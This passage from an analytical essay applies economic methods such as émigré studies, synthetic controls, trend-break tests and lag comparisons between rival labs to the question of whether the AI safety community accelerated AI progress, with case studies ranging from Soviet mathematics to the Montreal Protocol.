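Borjas and Doran trace much of this difference to early leaders and their students. Andrey Kolmogorov founded a school of probability in Moscow, and his student Vladimir Arnold started another line of research in geometry. In America, John Milnor and Raoul Bott played a similar role in the study of curved, many-dimensional spaces, and no comparable Soviet school appeared. But these examples were picked with hindsight, and politics and money also mattered. One American mathematician with Soviet contacts thought his counterparts avoided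 statistics because it meant handling politically sensitive data. Soviet mathematicians also had less money for equipment, so they would probably have neglected computer science regardless of who founded their schools.

The collapse of the Soviet Union then created a second experiment by bringing the two communities together. Around 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, which had about 29,000 active mathematicians. Between 1992 and 2008, the newcomers published 27 papers each on average, compared with 7 for the Americans.

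Borjas and Doran scored how closely each American's earlier work matched the Soviet pattern of specialisation, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Going from 0 to 1 reduced an American's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over 17 years, which is about a third of the average American's total. Few Americans scored near 1, and the highest score among the ten most prolific was 0.63, so most lost much less than a third.

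The American mathematicians best able to benefit from the Soviets' new ideas were also competing with them for jobs and journal space. In 1991–92 citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new American faculty posts in mathematics. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those the Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much.

The émigré chemists of the 1930s drew new people into their fields, while the Soviet mathematicians pushed some Americans out. The number of university posts in mathematics was roughly fixed, whereas an American firm could hire more chemists if it expected a profit. Where posts are fixed, adding talented people may do little for total output, and removing them may do less harm than one would expect from their record.

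The main threat to Borjas and Doran's estimate is that something other than the émigrés may have hurt Soviet-style fields after 1992, such as changes in what American funders and employers wanted at the end of the Cold War. The émigrés could also have affected the comparison group, since a department that hired a Russian expert in differential equations might have been unable to hire an American statistician.

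### What the drift says about inevitability

Both cases show that scientists who lose contact with one another begin to study different subjects. This does not refute the inevitabilists in Hacking's debate, who claim only that successful investigations of the same subject will reach equivalent results. Soviet mathematicians mostly answered different questions from the Americans, and nothing they published contradicted American mathematics.

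When Soviet and Western researchers did ask the same question, they sometimes reached the same answer within a few years of each other. Soviet rockets detected a belt of radiation around the Earth in 1959, and American scientists announced discovering the same belt in January 1962, although English translations of the Soviet reports had already appeared. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently proved a central theorem of computer science, about problems that seem to have no fast solution. Cook published it in 1971 and Levin in 1973. Cases like these are better evidence of inevitability than most multiple discoveries, because the researchers had less opportunity to influence one another.

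A question that one community neglected could go unanswered there for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When Soviet visitors arrived around 1990, he learned that mathematicians in their country had done a great deal of work on such problems. The anecdote shows that a community as large and well funded as American mathematics could go decades without developing methods that another community already had, though one case isn't enough to estimate a rediscovery rate.

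A community able to solve a problem can neglect it for decades because its members have learned to find other problems interesting. Merton's condition that enough investigators pay attention to the problem then goes unmet.

### Wartime contracts and the places that received them

During the Second World War, the American government deliberately created research communities in some places. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, under Vannevar Bush, spent about half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which housed the main radar laboratory, received the most.

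The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the long-term effects in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They looked at pairs of a county and a technology, such as electronics in the county around MIT, and compared pairs that had produced many inventions under the contracts with those that had produced few. Patenting in the first group pulled ahead after the war and was still ahead in the 1970s, long after the contracts had ended. New high-technology firms and jobs also appeared in these places. Nationally, invention shifted towards the technologies that the wartime office had funded.

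Bush's office wanted results quickly, so it gave the work to organisations that were already good at it, and some of the places that received contracts would have grown without them. Comparing prewar trends helps, but cannot reveal growth that was about to start. One county may also have gained at another's expense, if engineers moved to Boston from elsewhere. The national shift in technologies is better evidence of whether the programme changed the course of invention, because engineers moving within the country would not produce it. But radar and electronics might have grown rapidly after 1945 without the programme.

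### Anti-nuclear protest in four countries

Protest movements try to stop a technology or promote an alternative, and researchers have judged their effects mainly by comparing places. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the campaigns against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. All four countries had active movements in the 1970s, but the results differed.

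Kitschelt attributed the differences to how easily outsiders could influence policy in each political system and how well each government could carry out its policies.

| Country | Outsiders' access to policy | Government's ability to carry out policy | What happened to nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Became an election issue, and after a referendum in 1980 parliament decided on a phase-out |
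| United States | Open | Weak | Stricter regulation and lawsuits caused delays and raised costs |
| France | Closed | Strong | The building programme went ahead largely as planned |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Site occupations and court cases held up many projects |

If Kitschelt is right, a movement's effect depends heavily on the institutions around it. A campaign that could stop a technology in one country might achieve almost nothing in another, so the average effect of movements would not help much in predicting the next case.

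Having only one country for each combination of features weakens the comparison. France also had little coal or oil of its own, and in America the demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had expected, which would have led them to cancel reactors even without protests. Four countries are too few to separate these explanations statistically, so the argument depends on tracing how decisions were made in each. The outcomes also changed later. Sweden still runs nuclear reactors, while Germany shut down its last ones in 2023, so a study that measured the same movements' success today would rank them differently.

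### Movements and wind power

Some of the same campaigners wanted wind power instead. *Tilting at Windmills?* (2009), by Wesley Sine and Brandon Lee, compares the beginnings of wind power across US states between 1978 and 1992. A federal law of 1978 had made electricity companies buy power from small independent producers, so entrepreneurs could sell electricity from wind. Sine and Lee found more attempts to start wind-power businesses in states where environmental groups had more members, largely because those states adopted more favourable rules. Strong winds and skilled workers also encouraged new businesses more where the groups were larger.

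Fifty states provide more data than four countries, but comparing them doesn't solve the main problem with studies of movements, which is that movements grow where conditions already favour them. A state whose residents worry about pollution will have many members of environmental groups, but also many voters, officials and investors who like wind power. If each additional 10,000 members led to one new wind company, but states with 10,000 more members also had sympathetic investors who would start two companies anyway, a simple comparison would credit the members with all three. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as income or wind speed, but not for unmeasured enthusiasm for wind power.

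A comparison of Denmark and the United States is more informative about the form the technology took. In *Bricolage versus Breakthrough* (2003), Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe described how American engineers, many from the aerospace industry, tried to build light, advanced wind turbines from the start. Danish carpenters, blacksmiths and makers of farm machinery built small, heavy ones and improved them step by step. Owners shared performance figures, and a national test station worked with the manufacturers. The American government spent many times as much on research, but the Danish machines were more reliable, and Danish firms took a large share of the California market in the 1980s. The basic Danish design, with three blades facing the wind, became the world standard.

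Denmark had a strong movement against nuclear power, and some of the people who built and bought the early turbines belonged to it. Their enthusiasm helped keep the makers in business while the machines were still poor. But Denmark also had a suitable design from the 1950s, subsidies for buyers and an industry used to making sturdy farm equipment. With only two countries, we can't tell how much each contributed.

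The two countries were not independent either. Danish manufacturers grew quickly because generous tax credits had created a boom in California. American policy, which environmental groups had helped shape, therefore contributed to the Danish design's success. Subtracting one country's results from the other's would miss this spillover and could count it against the American movement.

### Rain on the day of a protest

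To separate a movement's effect from the conditions that produced it, researchers need something that strengthens the movement in some places by chance. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and co-authors, uses the weather on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people at home in some counties, so the paper compares rainy and dry counties that had been about equally likely to have rain that day.

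Rain serves as an instrument here, as the fields of dismissed chemists did for Moser and colleagues. In the simplest version,

effect per protester = (votes in dry counties − votes in rainy counties) / (protesters in dry counties − protesters in rainy counties)

Suppose dry counties average 600 protesters and otherwise similar rainy counties average 400, and the movement's candidates later receive 1,000 more votes in the dry ones. Each additional protester then accounts for 1,000/200 = 5 votes. In the actual study, good weather led to stronger local groups, more Republican votes in the 2010 elections and more conservative voting by members of Congress. Each additional protester accounted for considerably more than one vote, so the rallies must have persuaded or mobilised people who had not attended.

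This method requires that rain on that day affected the election only through the rallies. One wet afternoon is unlikely to change a vote 19 months later for some other reason, so the assumption is more plausible here than in studies that use rainfall over a whole season. But a single storm can cover hundreds of counties, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than counties. People in rainy counties also saw the rallies in sunny counties on television. If that persuaded some of them, the comparison understates the total effect.

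Rain also changed only the size of the rallies. The study can therefore show what a few hundred more protesters achieved in a county, but not what American politics would have been like without the Tea Party.

### Why this is difficult for AI

All the statistical studies here rely on many places or fields, some of which the event affected much more than others. Waldinger could make comparisons with universities that lost no one, Iaria and colleagues with fields that hardly used foreign research, and Madestam and co-authors with counties where it rained. AI has only a handful of leading developers. Three are safety-motivated labs, and the rest are too closely tied to them to show what AI would have been like without the AI safety community.

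Comparing cities or countries has a similar problem. The AI safety community is strongest around San Francisco and London, which already had many machine-learning researchers and investors. Its members would appear to have caused growth that was likely to happen there anyway, as would environmentalists in a state that already favours wind power.

Even a perfect comparison of places would miss much of the effect, because the technology spreads everywhere. Suppose that the community had a local effect on the places where it was strong and also a worldwide effect:

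change in strongly affected places = local effect + worldwide effect

change in other places = worldwide effect

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in comparison places from the change where the community is based, which leaves only the local effect. If the community had brought advanced AI forward by three years for the whole world, with no additional effect near San Francisco, the estimate would be zero. A synthetic control would also give zero, because the places used to build it would have received the technology three years early too.

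AI research has many subfields, and the AI safety community funded work in some and ignored others. A study modelled on the one of émigré chemists could compare the funded subfields with the ignored ones to see where new researchers went. Because funders choose topics that already look promising, the study would need funding decisions that depended partly on chance, such as grants that a funder narrowly approved or rejected. It could show whether the community changed what AI researchers worked on, but not when the most capable systems would have arrived without the community.

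## Synthetic controls: building a stand-in for the missing world

When an event affects a single state, country or research field, it is often hard to find an unaffected one that closely resembles it. A synthetic control combines several instead. In 2003 the economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal used a weighted average of two other Spanish regions to estimate how the Basque economy would have grown without terrorism. Economists have since applied the method to tobacco policy, new universities and, in one case, the direction of a technology.

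### How to choose the weights

Call the affected place unit 1. The donor pool is the set of unaffected places that might resemble it, numbered from 2 upwards. A researcher gives each donor j a weight wⱼ. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to 1. If Yⱼₜ is the outcome for unit j in year t, the estimated effect of the event in that year is

effect = Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + w₄Y₄ₜ + …)

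The part in brackets is the synthetic control.

To find the weights, the researcher lists some predictors of the outcome, such as income, education and the outcome's own earlier values, all measured before the event. Let Xₕ₁ be the value of predictor h for the affected unit and Xₕⱼ its value for donor j. A computer then searches for the weights that make this distance as small as possible:

√( Σₕ vₕ · (Xₕ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)² )

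Here vₕ is the importance of matching predictor h. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes one way to set it. Researchers calculate the weights from the first half of the years before the event, trying different values of vₕ, and keep the values that best predict the second half.

The calculation uses only data from before the event, so a researcher can fix the weights before seeing the result. Most donors usually get a weight of zero, so readers can easily see which donors make up the comparison and object to it.

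Suppose a government opens a research institute in region A at the end of year 3. The table gives patents per million people in A and in three donor regions, B, C and D. Weighting B by 0.5, C by 0.3 and D by 0.2 matches A's figures for the first three years. In year 1, for example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 19.

| Year | B | C | D | Synthetic A | Actual A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
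| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 30 | 30 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 22 | 40 | 30 | 29 | 38 | 9 |

The institute's estimated effect is 6 patents in year 4 and 9 in year 5, or 7.5 on average. A difference-in-differences comparison with the plain average of the three donors would give 9.4, because it puts too much weight on D, where patenting had been declining.

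Difference-in-differences also fails when hidden differences between regions matter more in some years than in others. A region full of small engineering firms might do well in one decade and badly in the next. If a synthetic control has matched the region through many years of booms and slumps, it probably has about the same mix of hidden characteristics. A match over a few years could be luck, especially with many donors to choose from, so the perfect match in the example is not very reassuring.

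### Placebo tests

With one affected unit, the usual statistical tests help little. Researchers instead repeat the procedure for every donor, pretending that the event happened there. If many of these placebo runs produce gaps as large as the real one, the real gap could easily be due to chance.

Some donors are hard to match even before the event. Region D had 40 patents in year 1 and no other region had more than 20, so any synthetic D would be wrong by at least 20 from the start. A gap of 20 in year 5 would then mean very little. For this reason researchers compare each unit's typical gap after the event with its typical gap before:

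ratio = √(average squared gap after) / √(average squared gap before)

The placebo probability is the share of all units, including the affected one, whose ratio is at least as high as the affected unit's. With three donors, it can't be lower than 1/4, however large the effect. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 donors.

### California's tobacco programme

In November 1988 Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and funded anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales then dropped sharply, but they had already been declining faster in California than elsewhere. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) estimated what sales would have been without the programme.

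They left out the District of Columbia and 11 states that had started large tobacco control programmes or raised their cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents. Synthetic California is a weighted average of five of the remaining 38 states: Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%). In 1988, cigarette sales were 90.1 packs per person in California, compared with 91.6 in synthetic California and an average of 114.2 across all 38 states.

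By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in synthetic California. An earlier study compared California with the rest of the country and estimated a reduction of about 14 packs in 1997, compared with 24 using the synthetic control. Abadie and colleagues think the estimates differ partly because the rest of the country included states that had since passed similar laws.

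California's average squared gap was about 130 times as large after the programme as before it. None of the 38 donor states had a ratio that high, so the placebo probability is 1/39, or 0.026. But California was not chosen at random, so although the figure shows that its divergence was very unusual among American states, it does not rule out some other cause that affected California alone.

### Conditions and repairs

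The later gap is a good estimate of the effect only if several things are true:

- The synthetic control followed the affected unit closely for a long time beforehand. This is impossible when the unit is more extreme than every donor, as New Hampshire was in the placebo runs, because it had the highest cigarette sales of any donor in every year before 1988.
- The event did not affect the donors. If hostility to smoking spread from California to Utah, sales would have fallen there too, and the estimate of 26 packs is too low.
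- Nobody acted in anticipation of the event. Where they might have, researchers can move the starting date back to when people could first have reacted.
- Nothing else of importance happened to the affected unit alone.
- The outcome is roughly proportional to the predictors, as the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, points out. A city with 1,000 engineers may not behave like the average of one with none and one with 2,000.

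Statisticians have developed fixes for some of these problems. Augmented synthetic control, which Eli Ben-Michael, Avi Feller and Jesse Rothstein published in 2021, uses a separate statistical model to predict how much of any remaining mismatch will carry over into later years, then subtracts that amount. This helps when the fit is slightly off, but it brings back some of the extrapolation that the limits on the weights were meant to prevent. *A General Synthetic Control Framework of Estimation and Inference*, a project at the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes another version, which penalises donors that individually look very different from the affected unit, even if their average matches it. Neither method helps if the event affected the donors or if something else happened at the same time.

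### Swedish colleges that became universities

In 1999 the Swedish government turned the colleges in Karlstad and Örebro into full research universities, partly to encourage innovation in their regions. Bonander, Jakobsson and colleagues (2016), in *Universities as engines for regional growth?*, built a synthetic control for each region from eight regions without a research university.

Both regions gained professors and awarded more doctorates than their synthetic counterparts. The increase in doctorates was to be expected, since a college without university status could award them in a few subjects at most. Income per person followed the synthetic controls almost exactly for the next 13 years. Patent applications did not increase in Värmland, the region around Karlstad. They seemed to increase in Örebro, but the synthetic control had matched Örebro's earlier patenting poorly, and Bonander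 and colleagues advise caution about this result.

The study had only six years of earlier income data, and with eight donor regions the placebo probability could not have been lower than 1/9. About half of the two universities' doctorates were in the social sciences, which rarely lead to patents. At most Swedish universities, only about 30% of students still live in the region ten years after they start. Graduates who moved to the donor regions would have raised incomes there, so the comparison could miss a benefit to Sweden as a whole.

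### The Montreal Protocol and the search for new chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and sprays. Scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their production. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited the treaty with starting the research that produced substitutes. Others, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued that American manufacturers had already begun switching to safer chemicals, which would mean the technology had made the treaty possible.

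In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested these accounts using molecules as the units instead of places. Chemists already knew roughly which molecules might work, because a substitute needed a structure similar to that of a CFC. They didn't know how toxic the candidates were, how to make them cheaply or how to adapt existing equipment to them. Dugoua listed 14 candidates and searched American patents and scientific articles for every name each one went by, including 39 other names for HCFC-22.

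The donors were hazardous air pollutants, a legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Like the 14 substitutes, these chemicals have many industrial uses, but they have nothing to do with ozone. About 40% of the patents mentioned more than one molecule, so Dugoua treated the substitutes as a single unit and counted each patent once. Dugoua then weighted 30 pollutants with similar numbers of documents to match the substitutes in both document counts and subject matter, using data only up to 1985 in case companies had anticipated the treaty.

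On this evidence the treaty led to 84 additional patents a year between 1988 and 1992, and 49 additional articles a year between 1988 and 1995. Other methods gave much larger increases:

| Method | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with no comparison molecules | +551% | +594% |
| Difference-in-differences | about +400% | +576% |
| Synthetic control | +135% | +177% |

These estimates are not fully comparable. The first row covers more years, and the first two rows count a patent once for every substitute it mentions, which exaggerates growth if later patents tended to list more substitutes. The synthetic control estimates seem more stable than the difference-in-differences estimates. In an earlier draft, *International Environmental Agreements and Directed Technological Change* (2018), Dugoua put the synthetic control estimates at 144% and 189%, close to the later figures.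 The difference-in-differences estimate for articles in that draft was only 95%, based on different pollutants and a different period.

The increase in patents gives a rough estimate of the years gained. If progress depended only on the number of patents, then with 2.35 times as many a year, five years of work under the treaty would equal nearly 12 years without it. Chemists would have achieved what they had by the end of 1992 almost seven years sooner than they would have without the treaty. That is probably an overestimate, because rival firms patent overlapping inventions and a patent that merely mentions a substitute counts as much as one for manufacturing it.

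Dugoua checked most of the method's conditions. Research on substitutes might have drawn chemists away from the pollutants, which would make the treaty's effect look too large. But 75% of the organisations that patented on substitutes had never patented on the main pollutants in the synthetic control. This is only partly reassuring, since the other quarter included Dow and BASF, which file a lot of patents.

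Anticipation is harder to dismiss because DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Dugoua agrees that companies did some early research but says they stopped around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty. Monthly patent counts instead rose gradually, although DuPont and another large producer, Allied, applied for some influential patents within weeks. Firms that had never patented on these molecules accounted for 43% of the later patents, so much of the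 work was probably new.

The weakest point is that the discovery of the ozone hole affected the same molecules as the treaty. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985 and established in March 1988 that CFCs had caused it. Dugoua considered whether consumer pressure explained the increase in patenting, but found that patenting also rose for substitutes used only in industrial products. Still, the discovery could have led individual governments to ban CFCs even if the negotiations in Montreal had failed. A synthetic control built from air pollutants can't separate the effect of the treaty from that of the discovery, because neither concerned those pollutants. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992 and the national laws that followed. It is good evidence that the international effort as a whole redirected chemical research, but weaker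 evidence about the effect of signing the treaty in 1987.

### Trying the method on AI

To estimate how much the AI safety community sped up AI, a researcher would need an affected unit, a start date for the effect, and donor units unaffected by the community. The community grew gradually over about two decades, so there is no obvious date. The founding of DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015 might work, but with either date, each choice of affected unit violates at least one of the method's conditions.

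| Affected unit | Possible donors | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or Britain | Other rich countries | Spillovers: researchers everywhere read the same papers and use the same models |
| A safety-motivated lab | Other AI labs | No earlier record to match, and the rivals reacted to it |
| Machine learning | Other computing fields | Another shock: neural networks suddenly began to work much better |
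| AI worldwide | Other technologies, such as batteries or gene editing | Poor fit: these do not rise and fall with AI |

Other fields of computing look like the most promising donors, because many have decades of papers and some share funders and students with machine learning. But in 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers and companies rushed into machine learning. If a researcher used databases, computer graphics and cryptography as donors and the founding of DeepMind as the event, the gap after 2012 between machine learning and its synthetic control would combine DeepMind's effect with the contest's. Using OpenAI's founding instead would put the contest before the event, but by 2015 machine learning may have been growing faster than every donor, so no weighted average of them could match its growth.

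The donors would also have been affected. Computer graphics researchers adopted neural networks, which would make the gap too small. The gap would be too large if based on databases, because students who might have studied them chose machine learning. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

A study of a single lab also has few rival labs to use as donors. With seven, the placebo probability could not fall below 1/8, however large the lab's effect.

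### Recent attempts, and questions the method could answer

Researchers have begun to use synthetic controls to study the effects of AI tools, which is easier than explaining AI's own progress. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined a surge of mathematics papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work before publication. The mathematics section listed 47,127 papers between January and August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. A synthetic control built from 18 other sections, mostly in physics, predicted 42,113, so the actual count was 11.9% higher than predicted. Among the 15 sections that could be matched well enough, mathematics had the highest ratio of later to earlier prediction error, which gives a placebo probability of 1/15, or 0.067.

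When Nee and colleagues repeated the exercise for the first eight months of 2025, the prediction missed by 6.6% in the other direction, so errors more than half the size of the 2026 gap can occur without any known cause. Physicists also use AI, and the number of their papers grew too. The 11.9% is therefore at most AI's additional effect on mathematics, beyond any effect it had on every field. Nee and colleagues present it as a measure of how unusual mathematics was in 2026, not of how much AI contributed.

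Comparisons are cleaner when AI reaches some places before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) describes a petition website that gave users in some countries a built-in AI writing tool before users elsewhere. Petitions in the countries with the tool became longer and used a more varied vocabulary than those in synthetic controls built from countries still without it, but they did worse on measures of success.

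Similar designs could answer narrower questions about the AI safety community, such as how a new laboratory affects its city. Simone Robbiano used a synthetic control to study patenting around Genoa after the Italian government founded the Italian Institute of Technology there. A similar study could look at a city such as Edmonton in Canada, where DeepMind opened a laboratory in 2017 and closed it in 2023. Other cities with strong universities but no such laboratory could serve as donors, and the outcomes might be AI start-ups, patents or the number of graduates who stay. London would be a worse choice than Edmonton because it already had more AI companies than any plausible donor. Researchers who moved to Edmonton from a donor city would be a spillover, though employment records could show how many moved.

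Synthetic controls could also help estimate how a funder changed one subfield. If a foundation began paying for research on how to interpret neural networks, a researcher could search the full text of papers for specific terms, as Dugoua did, and check whether the subject grew faster than a weighted mixture of other machine-learning topics. The subject would need a substantial record before the first grant. If hardly anyone had worked on it, a good fit would mean only that the real and synthetic counts were both near zero, as with doctorates in the Swedish regions. Since the weights depend only on earlier data, the researcher could publish them when the foundation announced its programme, years before anyone knew the result.

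### Looking for a break in one trend

Without any donors, a researcher can still ask whether a trend changed when the event happened. The simplest version fits this equation to a single series:

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Aₜ + d·(t − T₀)·Aₜ

Aₜ is 0 before the event at time T₀ and 1 afterwards. The old trend rises by b per year, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in the yearly rise. The counterfactual is the old trend, a + b·t, continued into later years.

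The researcher now has to assume that the trend would have continued unchanged, which a synthetic control does not require. In the example of region A, a straight line through the first three years predicts 24.7 patents in year 4 and 26.7 in year 5, so the institute's estimated effect in year 5 is 11.3 instead of 9. Patenting increased in all three donor regions that year, and a trend line cannot account for this. Abadie thinks such analyses work well for large effects that appear quickly, but that over longer periods other shocks make them much less reliable.

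The result also depends on the years and type of curve used to project the trend. Nee and colleagues projected the growth in mathematics papers between 2018 and late 2022 forward, and found 36.8% more papers in 2026 than predicted. Starting from 2020 instead raised the excess to 62.1%, since a small difference in slope becomes a large difference after several years. The choice between a straight line and steady doubling matters even more for a fast-growing technology. If a measure of progress goes from 10 to 20 to 40, a straight line through the last two values predicts 60 next, while steady doubling predicts 80. If the actual value after an event is 80, the straight line suggests the event had a large effect and steady doubling suggests it had none.

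Studies of breaks in measured AI progress, discussed in the next section, rely on these assumptions. They can also miss gradual influence. If the AI safety community had been speeding up AI steadily since 2010, most of its effect would already be part of the earlier trend, and a test for a break in 2020 could find nothing.

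## What the gaps between competing AI labs reveal

AI has no good outside comparison group, but comparing competing labs can help. If one lab reaches a milestone in January and a rival reaches it in November, the ten-month gap gives some idea of how much later the milestone would have come without the first lab.

### From a lag to a delay

Suppose lab A reaches a milestone and lab B reaches it L months later. If B worked independently, removing A would have delayed the milestone by L. Usually A affected B, so the lag needs adjusting:

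delay without A = L + c + s − d

Here c is the time B saved by copying A, s is how much sooner B started because A's success encouraged it, and d is the time B lost because A took staff or money that B would have had. With a lag of 10 months and some invented adjustments:

| How A affected B | Adjustment | Delay without A |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | none | 10 months |
| B read A's paper and saved 6 months | c = 6 | 16 months |
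| B started two years sooner because A had succeeded | s = 24 | 34 months |
| A hired some of B's researchers, which cost B 4 months | d = 4 | 6 months |

If losing those researchers delayed B by 12 months, then without that loss B would have reached the milestone two months before A did, and A would have slowed the technology down. The lag alone therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on A's effect. B may also be the wrong lab to compare with A, since a third lab that gave up when A published might otherwise have finished before B.

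### What the followers knew

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), in May 2020. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, announced a model of about the same size 14 months later, and DeepMind described a larger one, Gopher, 18 months after GPT-3. Both labs had OpenAI's paper, which gave the model's size, its mix of training text and the computing power it took, so without OpenAI a model of this size would probably have taken more than 14 months longer to appear. It might not have taken much more, because Google had already trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T5, in 2019. But Google and OpenAI had been influencing each other for years. OpenAI's first GPT used the transformer, a network design from Google, and Google then made a version of its BERT model the same size as GPT to compare the two.

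With chatbots, followers needed less technical help. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot in 2022. By then, the development of a capable chatbot hardly depended on any one lab, though a public launch may have. Google's short lag mostly reflects how quickly it could release something it had been holding back, and nobody knows how long it would have waited without ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes Chinese labs scrambling to build their own models after ChatGPT, while commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, so s may have been large for those labs.

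The case of reasoning models is better documented. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they learn to do so largely by trial and error on problems with checkable solutions. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4.3 months. DeepSeek had shown an early version in November, little more than two months after o1-preview. The full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, took longer to match. The first Chinese model to score higher on a capability index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came from Alibaba in July 2025, seven months later.

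DeepSeek had already published GRPO, the training method it later used for R1, in February 2024. But OpenAI had shown that the general approach worked, with graphs of scores rising as the model trained more and thought for longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab succeeds, others realise that they can too and put in more effort. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, despite limited public information. DeepSeek might have built R1 without OpenAI's example, but 4.3 months probably underestimates how long that would have taken.

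Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A lab cannot see a rival's release and train a comparable model within a few weeks, so each lab would probably have made its advance without the other's announcement. But both labs are safety-motivated and share an origin, so, as with the J/psi particle, the coincidence shows only that either team could replace the other.

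Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, was a more distant follower. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of training their systems on millions of exchanges with American models, a practice often called distillation. If the accusation is true, removing Anthropic would also have slowed Moonshot. Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a lab come close to the leaders with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

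### Gaps between countries and kinds of model

Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one scale. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI has used the index to compare American and Chinese models, and has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Its *Open-weight models* lists more recent results on particular skills.

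| Follower and leader | Period or date of finding | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Open behind closed models | January 2023 – October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Open behind closed models | January – May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open behind closed, visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open behind closed, hacking skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

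Epoch AI's 4-month figure depends on a lenient rule that counts an open model as having caught up when the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model's estimated score must be higher, the lag rises to 6 months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is nearly 7 months of progress at the best models' recent rate of about 14 points a year. Even that estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models.

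Government tests give similar figures. CAISI, an American government testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI put GLM-5.2 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

The lag can also vary by skill. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with the Chinese model Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks ten weeks later. But success on general benchmarks does not refute an estimate about hacking. Epoch AI's October figure is also within Amodei's range.

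Companies release models in steps, so the measured lag of a single model depends on what it is compared with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a follower can be compared with the next-higher-scoring model, the next-lower-scoring one, or a smooth trend. Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, was 4.4 months behind the record-setting American model just above it (GPT-5.4 Pro), 5.3 months behind the one just below it (GPT-5.3 Codex) and 5.1 months behind the trend line.

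The time a model spends in first place doesn't measure the gap between rival companies, because a company often overtakes its own model. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median time in first place since then at about seven weeks. Of the 12 times a new reasoning model took the lead between September 2024 and June 2026, seven were OpenAI replacing its own model.

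### Removing all three labs

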